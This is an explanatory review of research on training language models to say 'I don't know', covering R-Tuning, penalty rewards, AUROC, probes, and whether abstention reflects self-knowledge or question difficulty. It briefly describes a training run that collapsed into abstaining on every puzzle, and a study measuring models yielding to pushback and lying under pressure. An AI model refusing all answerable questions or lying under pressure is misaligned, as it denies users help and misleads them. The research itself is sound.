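# Does training a language model to abstain teach it self-knowledge or question difficulty?

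## How language models are trained to say "I don't know"

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a passage from a very large body of text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on questions paired with good answers, and often by rewarding answers that a person or an automatic checker approves of. The assistant will then answer almost any question fluently, including those about facts that its training text mentioned once or not at all. Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination.

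One remedy is abstention, or declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know" or choosing a "no answer" option. Abstention training uses fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach a model to abstain on questions it would otherwise get wrong. Models trained this way usually give fewer wrong answers, but it is harder to say what they have learned. To abstain well, a model has to separate the questions it would get right from the ones it would get wrong. It could do this using some internal sign of whether it has the relevant fact. It could also have learned that certain kinds of question are hard, such as those about the birthplaces of minor public figures. A person could learn the same thing by marking enough test papers, without examining the model.

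The two methods usually give the same result. They differ on questions where one model's knowledge is unlike that of the others, because it has learned an obscure fact or lacks an easy one.

### Relabelling a model's own mistakes

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that later papers still use as a baseline. The researchers ask a pre-trained model each question in a set once and compare its replies with the known answers. They used three open models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Questions the model answers correctly go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set.

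Next they rewrite the training examples to record the result. In the simplest variant, R-Tuning-R, they keep the answers to questions in the certain set and replace each answer in the uncertain set with one of 16 phrases such as "It is not known." Then they fine-tune the model on these examples in the ordinary way, raising the probability it gives to the target text after each question. When asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, the resulting model replied that it is not known, while a copy fine-tuned on ordinary answers replied "New York" (the correct answer is Miami).

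Replacement discards correct answers the model could have learned from, and it leaves the model able to give an answer or admit ignorance, but not both. The main version of R-Tuning therefore keeps the correct answer in every example. After the answer comes a prompt asking whether the model is sure it answered accurately from its internal knowledge, and the example ends with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on which set the question came from. In use, the model answers first and then says whether it is sure, so its judgement can draw on its answer as well as the question.

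On ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions, the R-Tuning-R version of the 7-billion-parameter model answered 44% of the test questions and got 86% of those right. The copy with ordinary fine-tuning answered every question and got 64% right. Over the whole test, the abstaining model gave only about 38 correct answers per hundred questions, compared with 64 for the other. Zhang and colleagues also tested the original model, before any fine-tuning, on the questions that the abstaining model had chosen to answer. It got 72% of them right, compared with 38% on the whole test. The abstaining model was clearly picking questions that the original model was more likely to get right, but it could have produced similar figures by picking easy questions.

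A single attempt is also a noisy test of what a model knows. On a multiple-choice exam with four options, a model that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time, and those questions will land in the certain set. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), from researchers at NAVER Cloud, Seoul National University and KAIST, replaces the single attempt with five, each with different worked examples in the prompt, and scores each question by the fraction of correct replies. Questions that score zero get a special "I don't know" token after their correct answer. The others get no token, and those with higher scores count for more in training. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 14% of the questions in a science set scored zero, as did 67% of those in a medical set. On the science questions, the model attached the "I don't know" token to 44% of its correct answers after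 R-Tuning, compared with 4% after training with the graded score.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

Reinforcement learning is another way to train a model to say "I don't know". The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. On problems with checkable answers, the usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores lower than an abstention.

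Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, changed the score to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer, where L is a penalty that the developer chooses. Suppose the model has a chance p of being right. Answering then earns, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L,

and abstaining earns 0. Answering pays only if p(1 + L) is greater than L, that is, if

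p > L / (1 + L).

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 83% for a penalty of 5, and 91% for a penalty of 10. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always answer, as in the usual scheme. The derivation doesn't specify how the model estimates p. The model could estimate it separately for each question, or use its average success rate on questions that look similar.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Every prompt included permission to abstain. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained, and about 15% of its answers were wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. At a penalty of 20, training collapsed and the model abstained on everything.

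In the run with a penalty of 10, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles around training step 80. By step 300 that had dropped to 10%, while abstention on the hard puzzles stayed above 95% throughout. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model was learning when to abstain and had not lost the ability to solve puzzles, which seems right. The model's final pattern of abstention closely follows puzzle difficulty.

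The method also works outside puzzles, with a milder trade-off. On competition mathematics, a penalty of 10 cut a 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, and the model abstained on about a third of the problems. Stating the penalty in the prompt, without abstention training, did much less. When the same researchers tried this with 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of the questions wrong.

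An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, based confidence labels on how often a model's answers agree with each other, rather than on an answer key. They sampled ten answers to each question and used a second model to group the answers that mean the same thing. An answer earns a reward for the label "sure" if its group contains at least five of the ten, and for the label "unsure" if the group is smaller. A model could earn this reward by giving the same wrong answer every time, so An and Xu added a separate reward for being correct. Agreement among answers is closer to the model's own state than a mark of right or wrong is, but a model's answers also tend to vary more on hard questions.

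### How to score an abstaining model

When a model abstains, evaluators can't tell whether it would have been right. They therefore also collect a forced answer, which is the answer the model gives when it isn't allowed to abstain. They can use forced answers to study several different questions.

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. It should appear next to every accuracy figure, because a model can achieve high accuracy on the questions it answers by answering very few.

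A model that states its confidence as a number is well calibrated if it gets about 70% of questions right when it claims 70% confidence, about 90% right when it claims 90%, and so on. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model's confidence is higher on a randomly chosen question it would get right than on a randomly chosen question it would get wrong, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score or halving them all doesn't change AUROC. This makes it the natural tool for telling whether a model has become better at judging its answers or only more cautious.

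It needs a graded score, however. If an evaluator records only whether the model answered or abstained, a model that answers everything gets 0.5 no matter how good its underlying ranking is, and moving its cut-off is enough to raise that figure.

Zhang and colleagues used another summary measure, average precision. To compute it, they ranked the answers by confidence and averaged the share of correct ones as the cut-off moved down the list. The score rises when a model ranks its answers better, but also when it gets more of them right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, their 3-billion-parameter model scored 25% with R-Tuning and 24% with ordinary fine-tuning. Random guessing among four options, with no ability to rank the answers, would score about the same.

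In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to output a graded score directly. This score, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, and the model gives it before proposing any answer. For a second score, P(True), the model first proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that it is correct. A developer can turn either score into abstention by adding a cut-off. P(IK) predicted success well, though less reliably on new kinds of task. It also rose when the prompt contained a relevant source text or a hint towards the solution of a mathematics problem. The score should rise in these cases, but anyone reading the same prompt could have made the same adjustment.

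A probe estimates the same quantity without asking the model for it. Researchers train a small classifier to predict whether the model's answer will be correct from its activations, the numbers its internal layers compute while it processes a question. A self-probe uses the activations of the model whose correctness it predicts, while a peer probe uses those of another model given the same question. If the peer probe predicts just as well, the useful information was probably in the question, or in something both models know about it. A good self-probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it when deciding to abstain.

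### What the training could have taught

Suppose that after training a model abstains more and makes fewer mistakes. At least four different changes could lie behind this.

The model may only have become more cautious. Such a threshold shift changes how readily the model abstains, but not how well it distinguishes what it knows from what it does not. In the run that ended with the model abstaining on every puzzle, it became as cautious as possible without separating the puzzles it could solve from those it could not.

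A model trained to abstain may have learned shared difficulty, which is how hard a question is for models in general rather than for that model in particular. Researchers can estimate shared difficulty from many models' answers, and a model could infer much of it from a question's wording and subject.

A learned profile is knowledge of which topics or question types one particular model tends to fail. A model might have learned in training that its answers on organic chemistry are usually wrong and its answers on French history are usually right, regardless of how other models perform. It can apply this knowledge by recognizing the topic of a question, without using any internal signal of whether it can answer that particular question.

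With item-level self-knowledge, the model uses its own internal state on a question to judge whether it can answer it. Suppose a model learned one of two equally obscure birthplaces but not the other. Because the two questions are equally obscure and belong to the same topic, neither difficulty nor a topic-level profile of the model will separate them.

A trained model could draw on some mix of shared question difficulty, a learned profile of its own strengths and weaknesses, and self-knowledge about the specific question. The practical question is how much each contributes, and the training signal does little to answer it. When the label comes from an answer key, it records only whether this model got the question right, and training strengthens whatever predicts that. Shared difficulty predicts it to the extent that models fail the same questions. A profile can predict it better, and the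 model's state on the question may do better still. Training therefore rewards all three without distinguishing between them.

A threshold shift can raise a model's total reward by correcting how often it abstains, even though it doesn't help predict which questions the model will get right. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and abstaining scores 0, a model that is right 30% of the time averages −0.4 points per question by always answering and 0 by never answering.

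The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that when OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra failed to give a correct answer on a test of factual recall, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time. In the other cases, it abstained or gave a partial answer. The firm's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so Gemini's lower rate could come from greater caution, a better sense of which questions are hard, or better self-knowledge, and the rates cannot show which.

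### One hundred questions

A model can become more accurate on the questions it answers without any self-knowledge. In an invented example, a model forced to answer 50 easy and 50 hard questions gets 45 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones right, which is 50% overall. If it follows the rule "abstain on hard questions", it answers only the easy ones and gets 90% of them right.

| | Would be right | Would be wrong |
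|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (model answers) | 45 | 5 |
| Hard questions (model abstains) | 5 | 45 |

Anyone with a list of the hard questions could apply this rule on the model's behalf, yet it raises accuracy from 50% on the full set to 90% on the answered questions, with 50% coverage.

AUROC compares each of the 50 questions the model would get right with each of the 50 it would get wrong, which makes 2,500 pairs. In 45 × 45 = 2,025 pairs, the question it would get right is easy and the other is hard, so the rule orders them correctly. In 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, the rule reverses the order. In the other 450, both questions are easy or both are hard, so the rule can't separate them and each pair counts as half, which adds 225. The total is 2,250 out of 2,500, an AUROC of 0.9.

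Within the easy group, the rule treats all 50 questions alike, so it cannot separate the 45 correct answers from the 5 wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. Its AUROC is also 0.5 within the hard group. All of its apparent skill comes from separating easy questions from hard ones. A calibration check would not have revealed this either, because a model that states 90% confidence on every easy question and 10% on every hard one is perfectly calibrated.

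With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, always answering earns 50 − 50 = 0 points, and the difficulty rule earns 45 − 5 = 40. A model that knew exactly which questions it would get right would answer only those 50 and earn 50 points. In this example, a model that learns only question difficulty therefore earns four-fifths of the maximum reward, which leaves ten points for learning anything subtler.

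An AUROC above 0.5 among questions of similar difficulty is not enough to show item-level self-knowledge, because the model may be ranking questions by topic. Suppose that 10 of the 50 hard questions are about chess, and that the model's 5 hits on hard questions all fall among those 10. A model that has learned only that it does better on chess will rank the hard chess questions above the other 40. Of the 5 × 45 = 225 pairs of a hit and a miss within the hard group, it orders 5 × 40 = 200 correctly and ties on 25, for an AUROC of about 0.94. Within the ten chess questions, however, its AUROC is 0.5, because it cannot distinguish the ones it can answer from the ones it can't. Only a score above 0.5 there, with topic fixed as well as difficulty (as far as the two groups measure it), would begin to look like item-level self-knowledge.

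### Introspection as privileged access

People who study this question often ask whether models can introspect. Introspection here means item-level self-knowledge and does not imply conscious experience. The test is whether the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same question and training labels lacks.

The requirement comes from work on self-prediction. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) use "introspection" for self-knowledge that is neither contained in a model's training data nor inferable from it. They fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and compared it with a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. The experiment trained self-prediction rather than abstention, but the same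 comparison applies to both. Song and colleagues (2025) also emphasise privileged self-access in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*.

By this standard, knowing which questions are hard for models in general is not introspection, because an observer can learn it from other models' results. A learned profile of the model's own strengths and weaknesses is not introspection either. It is knowledge about that particular model, but the observer has the training labels and can count from them how often the model fails at chemistry or succeeds at chess. A signal would count as introspection if it separated the questions the model gets right from otherwise similar ones it gets wrong, and if nobody could reconstruct it from the questions and labels.

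Privileged access is hard to demonstrate, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results so far as mixed. Some of the doubt comes from *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), in which Song and colleagues tested 21 open models by prompting, without training them in self-prediction or abstention. They point out that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model just because the two differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. Similarly, a peer probe can do worse than a self-probe because the peer is a weaker model or represents the subject badly. A model's advantage in predicting itself is therefore evidence of privileged access only if the observer is good enough to extract all the information already in the question and the labels.

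## The case that training teaches question difficulty

An outside observer can often predict which questions a language model will get wrong just by reading them. Most models can give Charles Darwin's year of birth, but many will get a professional wrestler's wrong. Models learn from much the same text, so they lack many of the same facts. On one view, abstention training teaches a model to recognise the kinds of question that models usually get wrong, as the observer does, and to decline them.

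People who hold this view accept that a model's activations carry information about whether it will be right, but they argue that most of this information is about the question. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) call the use of information about the question question-awareness, and reserve "self-awareness" for the use of information about the model itself. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) go further and describe reliable confidence estimation as "a cross-model skill", which a model learns from records of past successes and failures rather than by introspection.

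A model can earn much of the reward in training by learning which topics and question formats usually lead to wrong answers. If an outside predictor, given the same questions and grades, could predict the model's success as well as the model can, self-knowledge would not be needed to explain the model's predictions. Much of the research on this side consists of attempts to build such a predictor.

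Hardly any of this evidence comes from models trained to abstain. In most of the experiments, researchers tried to predict whether ordinary models would succeed. Xiao and colleagues come closest, because they fine-tuned models to predict their own success, but those models never had the option of declining to answer.

### Predicting success with a small encoder

Seo and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, factual questions and marked its answers. They trained a probe to predict the marks from the model's activations at the point where the answer begins. Then they trained a second classifier of the same design to predict the marks from the output of sBERT, a sentence encoder that turned each question into a list of numbers summarising its meaning. sBERT has 22.7 million parameters, about 1/350 as many as LLaMA, so it can store few facts of its own.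 The second classifier's only information about LLaMA came from the marks.

The second classifier's score is the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. Seo and colleagues subtract it from the probe's score to estimate how much the model's self-awareness contributes:

self-awareness ≈ AUROC of the probe − AQE.

They measured an AQE of 0.83 on ParaRel, which Zhang and colleagues used to test R-Tuning, and 0.67 to 0.70 on five other question sets. LLaMA's own probe scored 0.89 on ParaRel, only about six points higher than an encoder too small to know most of the answers.

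Seo and colleagues traced the encoder's success to several shortcuts, one of which comes from incomplete answer keys. In ParaRel, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. If this happens often, a classifier can learn that answers to questions about people's fields of work are usually marked wrong, which is a fact about the answer key.

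A model can also use a question's domain as a shortcut. In many ParaRel domains, LLaMA gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, so recognising the domain is almost enough to predict whether its answer will be correct. The type of question matters too, since guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. On the Mintaka dataset, LLaMA answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and only 40% of those that ask for a number.

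To remove the domain shortcut, Seo and colleagues trained both classifiers on some of ParaRel's domains and tested them on others. AQE's score fell from 0.83 to 0.58, not far above guessing. The score of the probe on LLaMA's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70, and the drop was similar for the 70-billion-parameter version, from 0.90 to 0.69. Much of the model's apparent self-knowledge had been knowledge of which domains it did badly in. Seo and colleagues suggest that the same shortcuts may have raised the scores Zhang and colleagues reported on ParaRel.

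### Why the subtraction misleads

After the domains were separated, the probe's lead over the encoder grew from 6 to 13 AUROC points. Seo and colleagues take this to mean that the probe relies more on information about the model once the shortcuts are gone, but a difference between AUROCs is an imprecise measure of that reliance.

A simple case shows the problem. Suppose the question supplies one signal and the model's own state supplies another, independent of the first. For each signal, the scores of questions the model gets right follow one bell curve, and the scores of those it gets wrong follow another of the same width. AUROC then depends only on how far apart the two curves are. It converts to a distance z, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. When a classifier combines the two signals as well as possible, the squares of the distances add:

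z² (both) = z² (question) + z² (model).

Before the domains were separated, the AUROCs on ParaRel were 0.888 for the probe and 0.826 for the encoder, which correspond to distances of 1.22 and 0.94. The model's own signal would then have a distance of √(1.22² − 0.94²) ≈ 0.78 and would reach an AUROC of about 0.78 on its own, far more than the six-point gap between the probe and the encoder suggests. After separation, the AUROCs were 0.703 and 0.576, which correspond to distances of 0.53 and 0.19, and the same calculation gives the model's signal an AUROC of about 0.69.

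So the model's contribution doubles under the subtraction but shrinks under this calculation. This calculation may also be wrong, since the two signals are unlikely to be independent. A model tends to lack facts in the domains where questions are hard. Seo and colleagues have good evidence that recognising domains inflated the probe's score, but we can't tell from their figures what share of the score comes from self-knowledge.

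Another of their results counts somewhat against the view that question-awareness explains everything. They told LLaMA to answer in one word and measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave its top candidates for the first token. On ParaRel this measure scored 0.69 with the domains mixed and 0.73 with them separated, slightly better than the probe on the harder test. A single number can carry little information about the topic. But it could still track difficulty shared across models, if LLaMA is less confident about facts that other models also lack.

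### What a stronger encoder can and cannot do

A small encoder may also miss information in the question. sBERT's output may indicate that a question asks for a politician's birth year but not how famous the politician is. AQE would then understate what a well-read outsider could predict.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a much stronger outside predictor, with no access to the model's activations. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, none of which they had trained to abstain. For each model, they trained a classifier on question embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which represents each question as 3,072 numbers. They compared these classifiers with question-only probes, which use a model's activations after it has processed the question and before it starts to answer. To build a probe, they averaged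 the activations separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, then drew a line from the "wrong" average to the "right" one. A new question's score is its position along that line.

On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the classifier using only OpenAI's embeddings beat the probe for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B the scores were 0.85 and 0.80. This is better evidence for the question-difficulty view than AQE provides, because here the outsider wins outright. (The probe was a deliberately simple one, and a more flexible probe might have closed the gap.)

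The result changed when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied both predictors, without retraining, to new sets of questions about which countries cities are in, the birth years of notable people, and Olympic gold medals. The probe scored higher in 17 of the 18 comparisons, including 0.88 against 0.67 for Llama 3.3 70B on the city questions. Neither method did much better than guessing on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, where the highest score for any model was about 0.60.

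Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude too quickly that the activations contain a signal of the model's own competence that the question's text lacks. The probe may have picked up how well known a person is, which is a large part of the difficulty that models share. For one of the models, Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores on the birth-year questions were those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Another language model's activations would probably reflect fame just as well. A peer probe, which reads another model's activations, could have tested this, but the study compared the probe only with text embeddings and with the confidence that each model stated in words.

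Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know" even though the prompt urged them to answer. The questions that drew this reply clustered at the low end of the probe's scale, below the ones the models answered incorrectly. What the probe measures therefore seems related to abstention. But a model that declines to answer questions about the most obscure people would produce this pattern whether it was responding to their obscurity or to its own ignorance.

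### Fixed labels and SelfAware

In some tests, the questions a model should decline are the same for every model. SelfAware, a dataset Yin and colleagues introduced in 2023, mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no definite answer, such as "What is a happy life?" and "Do you like to go to the mountains?" A model does well by telling the two kinds apart.

Seo and colleagues object that SelfAware fixes each question's label in advance. The question about mountains counts as unanswerable for a model with 1 billion parameters, a model with 70 billion and a human, however much each knows about mountains. A model can classify the question correctly using reading comprehension alone.

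The objection is sound, and it applies to any test with fixed labels. If one model has learned a person's birthplace and another has not, the first should answer a question about it and the second should abstain. Fixed labels cannot record this difference, but labels based on how each model answers when forced to can. Declining to say what a happy life is may be sensible, but it does not show which facts a model has learned.

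### Models that predict other models

Xiao and colleagues replaced the encoder with another language model about as capable as the one being predicted. They fine-tuned two large open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether a named model would answer a question correctly. Each learned to predict both its own correctness and the other's. They used roughly 10,000 questions from the MMLU exam for training and 3,500 for testing. In the version most relevant here, the predictor received the question and the name of the model but no answer.

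| Predictor | Predicting Llama3-70B | Predicting Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 77.6% accuracy, AUROC 0.747 | 82.8% accuracy, AUROC 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% accuracy, AUROC 0.753 | 83.1% accuracy, AUROC 0.763 |

Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2%. But Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either model.

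The AUROCs are more useful, because always saying "yes" would score 0.5. Qwen was slightly better than Llama at predicting both models. Averaging the two models' scores allows for this, and gives an AUROC of 0.755 for self-prediction and about 0.743 for predicting the other model. With 3,500 test questions and no error bars, a gap that small could easily be noise. If either model had privileged access to its own knowledge, that access improved its predictions very little here, though critics reply that averaging over questions on which the models agree could hide self-knowledge.

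When the predictor also received the answer, Qwen predicted Llama's success with 84.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted its own with 80.7%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. A predictor that sees the answer can judge whether it is correct, and it judges better when it knows more about the subject.

To build their Generalized Correctness Model, they fine-tuned a single smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. They compared it with eight specialists, each a copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on one model's record. All the predictors received the full answers. The general model averaged an AUROC of 0.87 on MMLU, compared with 0.83 for the specialists, and did better for all eight models. One of the eight was Qwen3-8B itself, so learning from seven other models' records helped it predict its own results. The general model also beat a specialist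 at predicting Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in its training data.

The general model had eight times as many training examples as each specialist, which could have made it better at checking answers. With the answers removed, it was still about two percentage points more accurate. Shared difficulty explains this remaining gain more easily, since other models' records would help here only if models fail in similar ways.

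### Shared difficulty or a learned profile

An outside model that succeeds by studying another model's past results may not have learned which questions are hard for models in general. Qwen2.5-72B used Llama's past results, so it may have learned Llama's particular strengths and weaknesses instead. The same applies to AQE, because Seo and colleagues trained their classifier on LLaMA's results rather than on an average over many models.

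An experiment by Xiao and colleagues helps separate self-knowledge from question difficulty. They retrained the general model without the name of the model whose answer it was judging. Its input was only the question and the chosen option, so it couldn't identify the model by its writing style. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, but AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. The name may have helped mostly with estimating how often each model is right overall, and very little with predicting which of its answers are right. That points to patterns common to all eight models, but it doesn't cleanly measure shared difficulty, because a predictor given the chosen option can also check whether it is correct.

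The claim that training teaches question difficulty depends on which of the two a model has learned, but denying introspection doesn't require separating them.

### Self-descriptions that fit any model

If training text gives models a general picture of what AI systems find hard, they should describe themselves generically even without extra training. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this in models with no special training in abstention or self-prediction. The test covered nine kinds of behaviour, including giving in to a user's pushback and lying under pressure. They measured how often each model showed each behaviour in different situations, asked it to predict those rates, and correlated its predictions with the measured rates.

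Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own behaviour. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. It was 0.28 when a model saw the same questions but was asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with a model's behaviour.

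One of the nine evaluations, Capability, concerns how well models do on different MMLU subjects. A model's results had a correlation of 0.83 with the average of other models' results, but only 0.43 with its own predictions. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects is specific to a model. With so little model-specific variation, this evaluation had almost no self-knowledge to detect at the subject level, so a model's failure to show any is weak evidence that it has none.

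These are also rates for whole subjects, and two models could each get 60% of the chemistry questions right but miss different ones. Blandfort and Pawar's result is evidence against models knowing their own profiles, but it leaves largely untested whether a model knows which individual questions it can answer.

They also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of self-prediction they were trained on but did not improve broadly on other kinds. The training also changed the behaviour the models were supposed to predict, so their new self-descriptions partly fitted the models as they were before training. R-Tuning runs the same risk because its labels record what a model knew before fine-tuning.

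### When a model's confidence tracks other models' failures

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, found that a model's uncertainty carries information about other models as well as about itself. They gave competition mathematics problems to eight ordinary open models, and defined the difficulty of a problem for one model as the share of the other seven that got it wrong. They reworded each problem in seven ways and recorded how often a model's answers disagreed.

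Bao and colleagues found that the less consistently a model answered a problem, the more of the other models failed it, with average correlations of 0.56 on one set of problems and 0.53 on another. When they kept only the problems that the model had originally answered correctly, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.42.

A model trained on An and Xu's confidence labels, which depend on agreement among its answers, may therefore learn much about shared difficulty. It would also learn other things, because a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in how the problems rank. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the measure of difficulty. When Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings had a correlation of 0.85 on one set of problems but only 0.52 on the other. A handful of models gives a rough estimate of difficulty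 for models in general, which is one reason to use item response theory.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, looked for question difficulty in a model's activations. They used mathematics problems whose difficulty had been rated from the results of many school students, and trained one set of probes to predict that rating and another to predict how often the model itself would succeed. The predictions correlated much more strongly with the students' difficulty (0.83 to 0.87) than with the model's own success (0.40 to 0.64). A model learning to abstain would apparently pick up general difficulty more easily than its own chance of success.

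There are two reasons for caution. For one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers estimated each success rate from only five attempts, so part of the shortfall may be noise in the target. The probes trained on that model's own success also predicted its failures better than the students' ratings did. This shows that the activations contain more than difficulty for humans, but the extra information may still be difficulty for models, which is different. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimated difficulty from the right and wrong answers of about 20 models, and these estimates had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.39 with difficulty for students across four sets of exam questions.

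Li and colleagues also asked the models to rate how hard the questions were. The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the students' results, as we would expect if the models shared a sense of difficulty. But the ratings barely predicted the models' own mistakes, with an average AUROC of 0.56 and a high of 0.67 for GPT-5. The test was somewhat unfair to the models because they were asked to rate difficulty for students and were given the correct answer to each question.

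*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, avoided the second of these problems by asking the model to rate a task's difficulty without asking it to solve the task. Accuracy was about 67% on both the quarter of tasks rated easiest and the next quarter, 59% on the third, and 38% on the quarter rated hardest. The models could identify the hardest tasks, but their ratings gave little information about the rest.

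These results are a problem for the simplest version of the question-difficulty view, because a model that used its own stated difficulty ratings to decide when to abstain would decide badly. If training does teach difficulty, it must either teach the model something new from the marks or draw on information in the model's activations that its ratings leave out.

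## The case that models act on their own confidence

When a model can abstain, its confidence predicts its choice much better than the usual measures of question difficulty do. Confidence here usually means the probability the model gives to its chosen answer, which researchers can read from its output without asking how confident it is. People who stress this evidence think an abstaining model is responding to an internal signal about the particular question, and has not merely learned to recognise hard questions.

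The experiments bear on two questions. The first is whether a model uses its internal confidence signal, in which case changing the signal should change how often the model abstains. The second is what the signal contains. A model could be unsure of a minor poet's birthplace because it never learned the fact, or because it is unsure about all minor poets, including the few whose birthplaces it knows. If it is unsure about all of them, it could abstain whenever its confidence was low without knowing anything about itself that an observer couldn't get from the question.

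None of the researchers trained a model to abstain. They gave finished models the option in a prompt. The models' developers may have trained them to decline some questions, but we can't determine from these experiments what abstention training adds.

### Measuring confidence before offering a way out

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a four-phase experiment, mainly on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into a multiple-choice test with four options per question. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the wrong options include Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

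In the first phase, GPT-4o had to answer all 1,000 questions, and it got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each chosen option, then used another 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities to match the model's accuracy as closely as possible. They took this measurement before adding an abstain option because that option changes the probabilities of the answers, and a low probability might then show only that the model was about to abstain.

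In the second phase, GPT-4o saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one, and said it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions.

Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of abstaining from several measurements at once:

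log-odds of abstaining = b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty + …

The other measurements were a retrieval score, which measured how closely the question matched text retrieved from Wikipedia, and ten numbers from a sentence encoder that summarised the question's meaning. With all the measurements on the same scale, confidence had an effect of 0.99, roughly ten times that of difficulty, the retrieval score or the strongest of the ten numbers. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence therefore cut the odds of abstaining by a factor of about 2.7. Confidence also predicted abstention in Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

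The competing measures were fairly weak. A third of the Wikipedia searches found nothing and got a score of zero. The ten numbers kept only 23% of the variation in the encoder's output, and the encoder was small. A stronger encoder, like the one that beat most of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes on trivia questions, would have been a harder test.

### Whose difficulty?

A more basic problem is that the difficulty score is GPT-4o's own accuracy on each question over 20 runs, with the answer options in a different order each time. A score for the difficulty that models share would have to be based on many models' results.

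For GPT-4o itself, the score already reflects the particular facts it lacks. Controlling for the score therefore removes much of what would count as self-knowledge, yet confidence predicted abstention about as strongly with the score in the regression as without it. So the part of GPT-4o's confidence that predicts its abstentions has little to do with how often it gets the question right. That part might still help predict whether GPT-4o answers correctly when the options are in one particular order.

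For the other three models, the score is GPT-4o's record, so it is only a crude measure of shared difficulty. Once the regression included confidence, the score no longer helped significantly to predict when DeepSeek and Qwen would abstain in the second phase. It did help for Gemma, which abstained more on questions that GPT-4o tended to get wrong, even at the same level of its own confidence.

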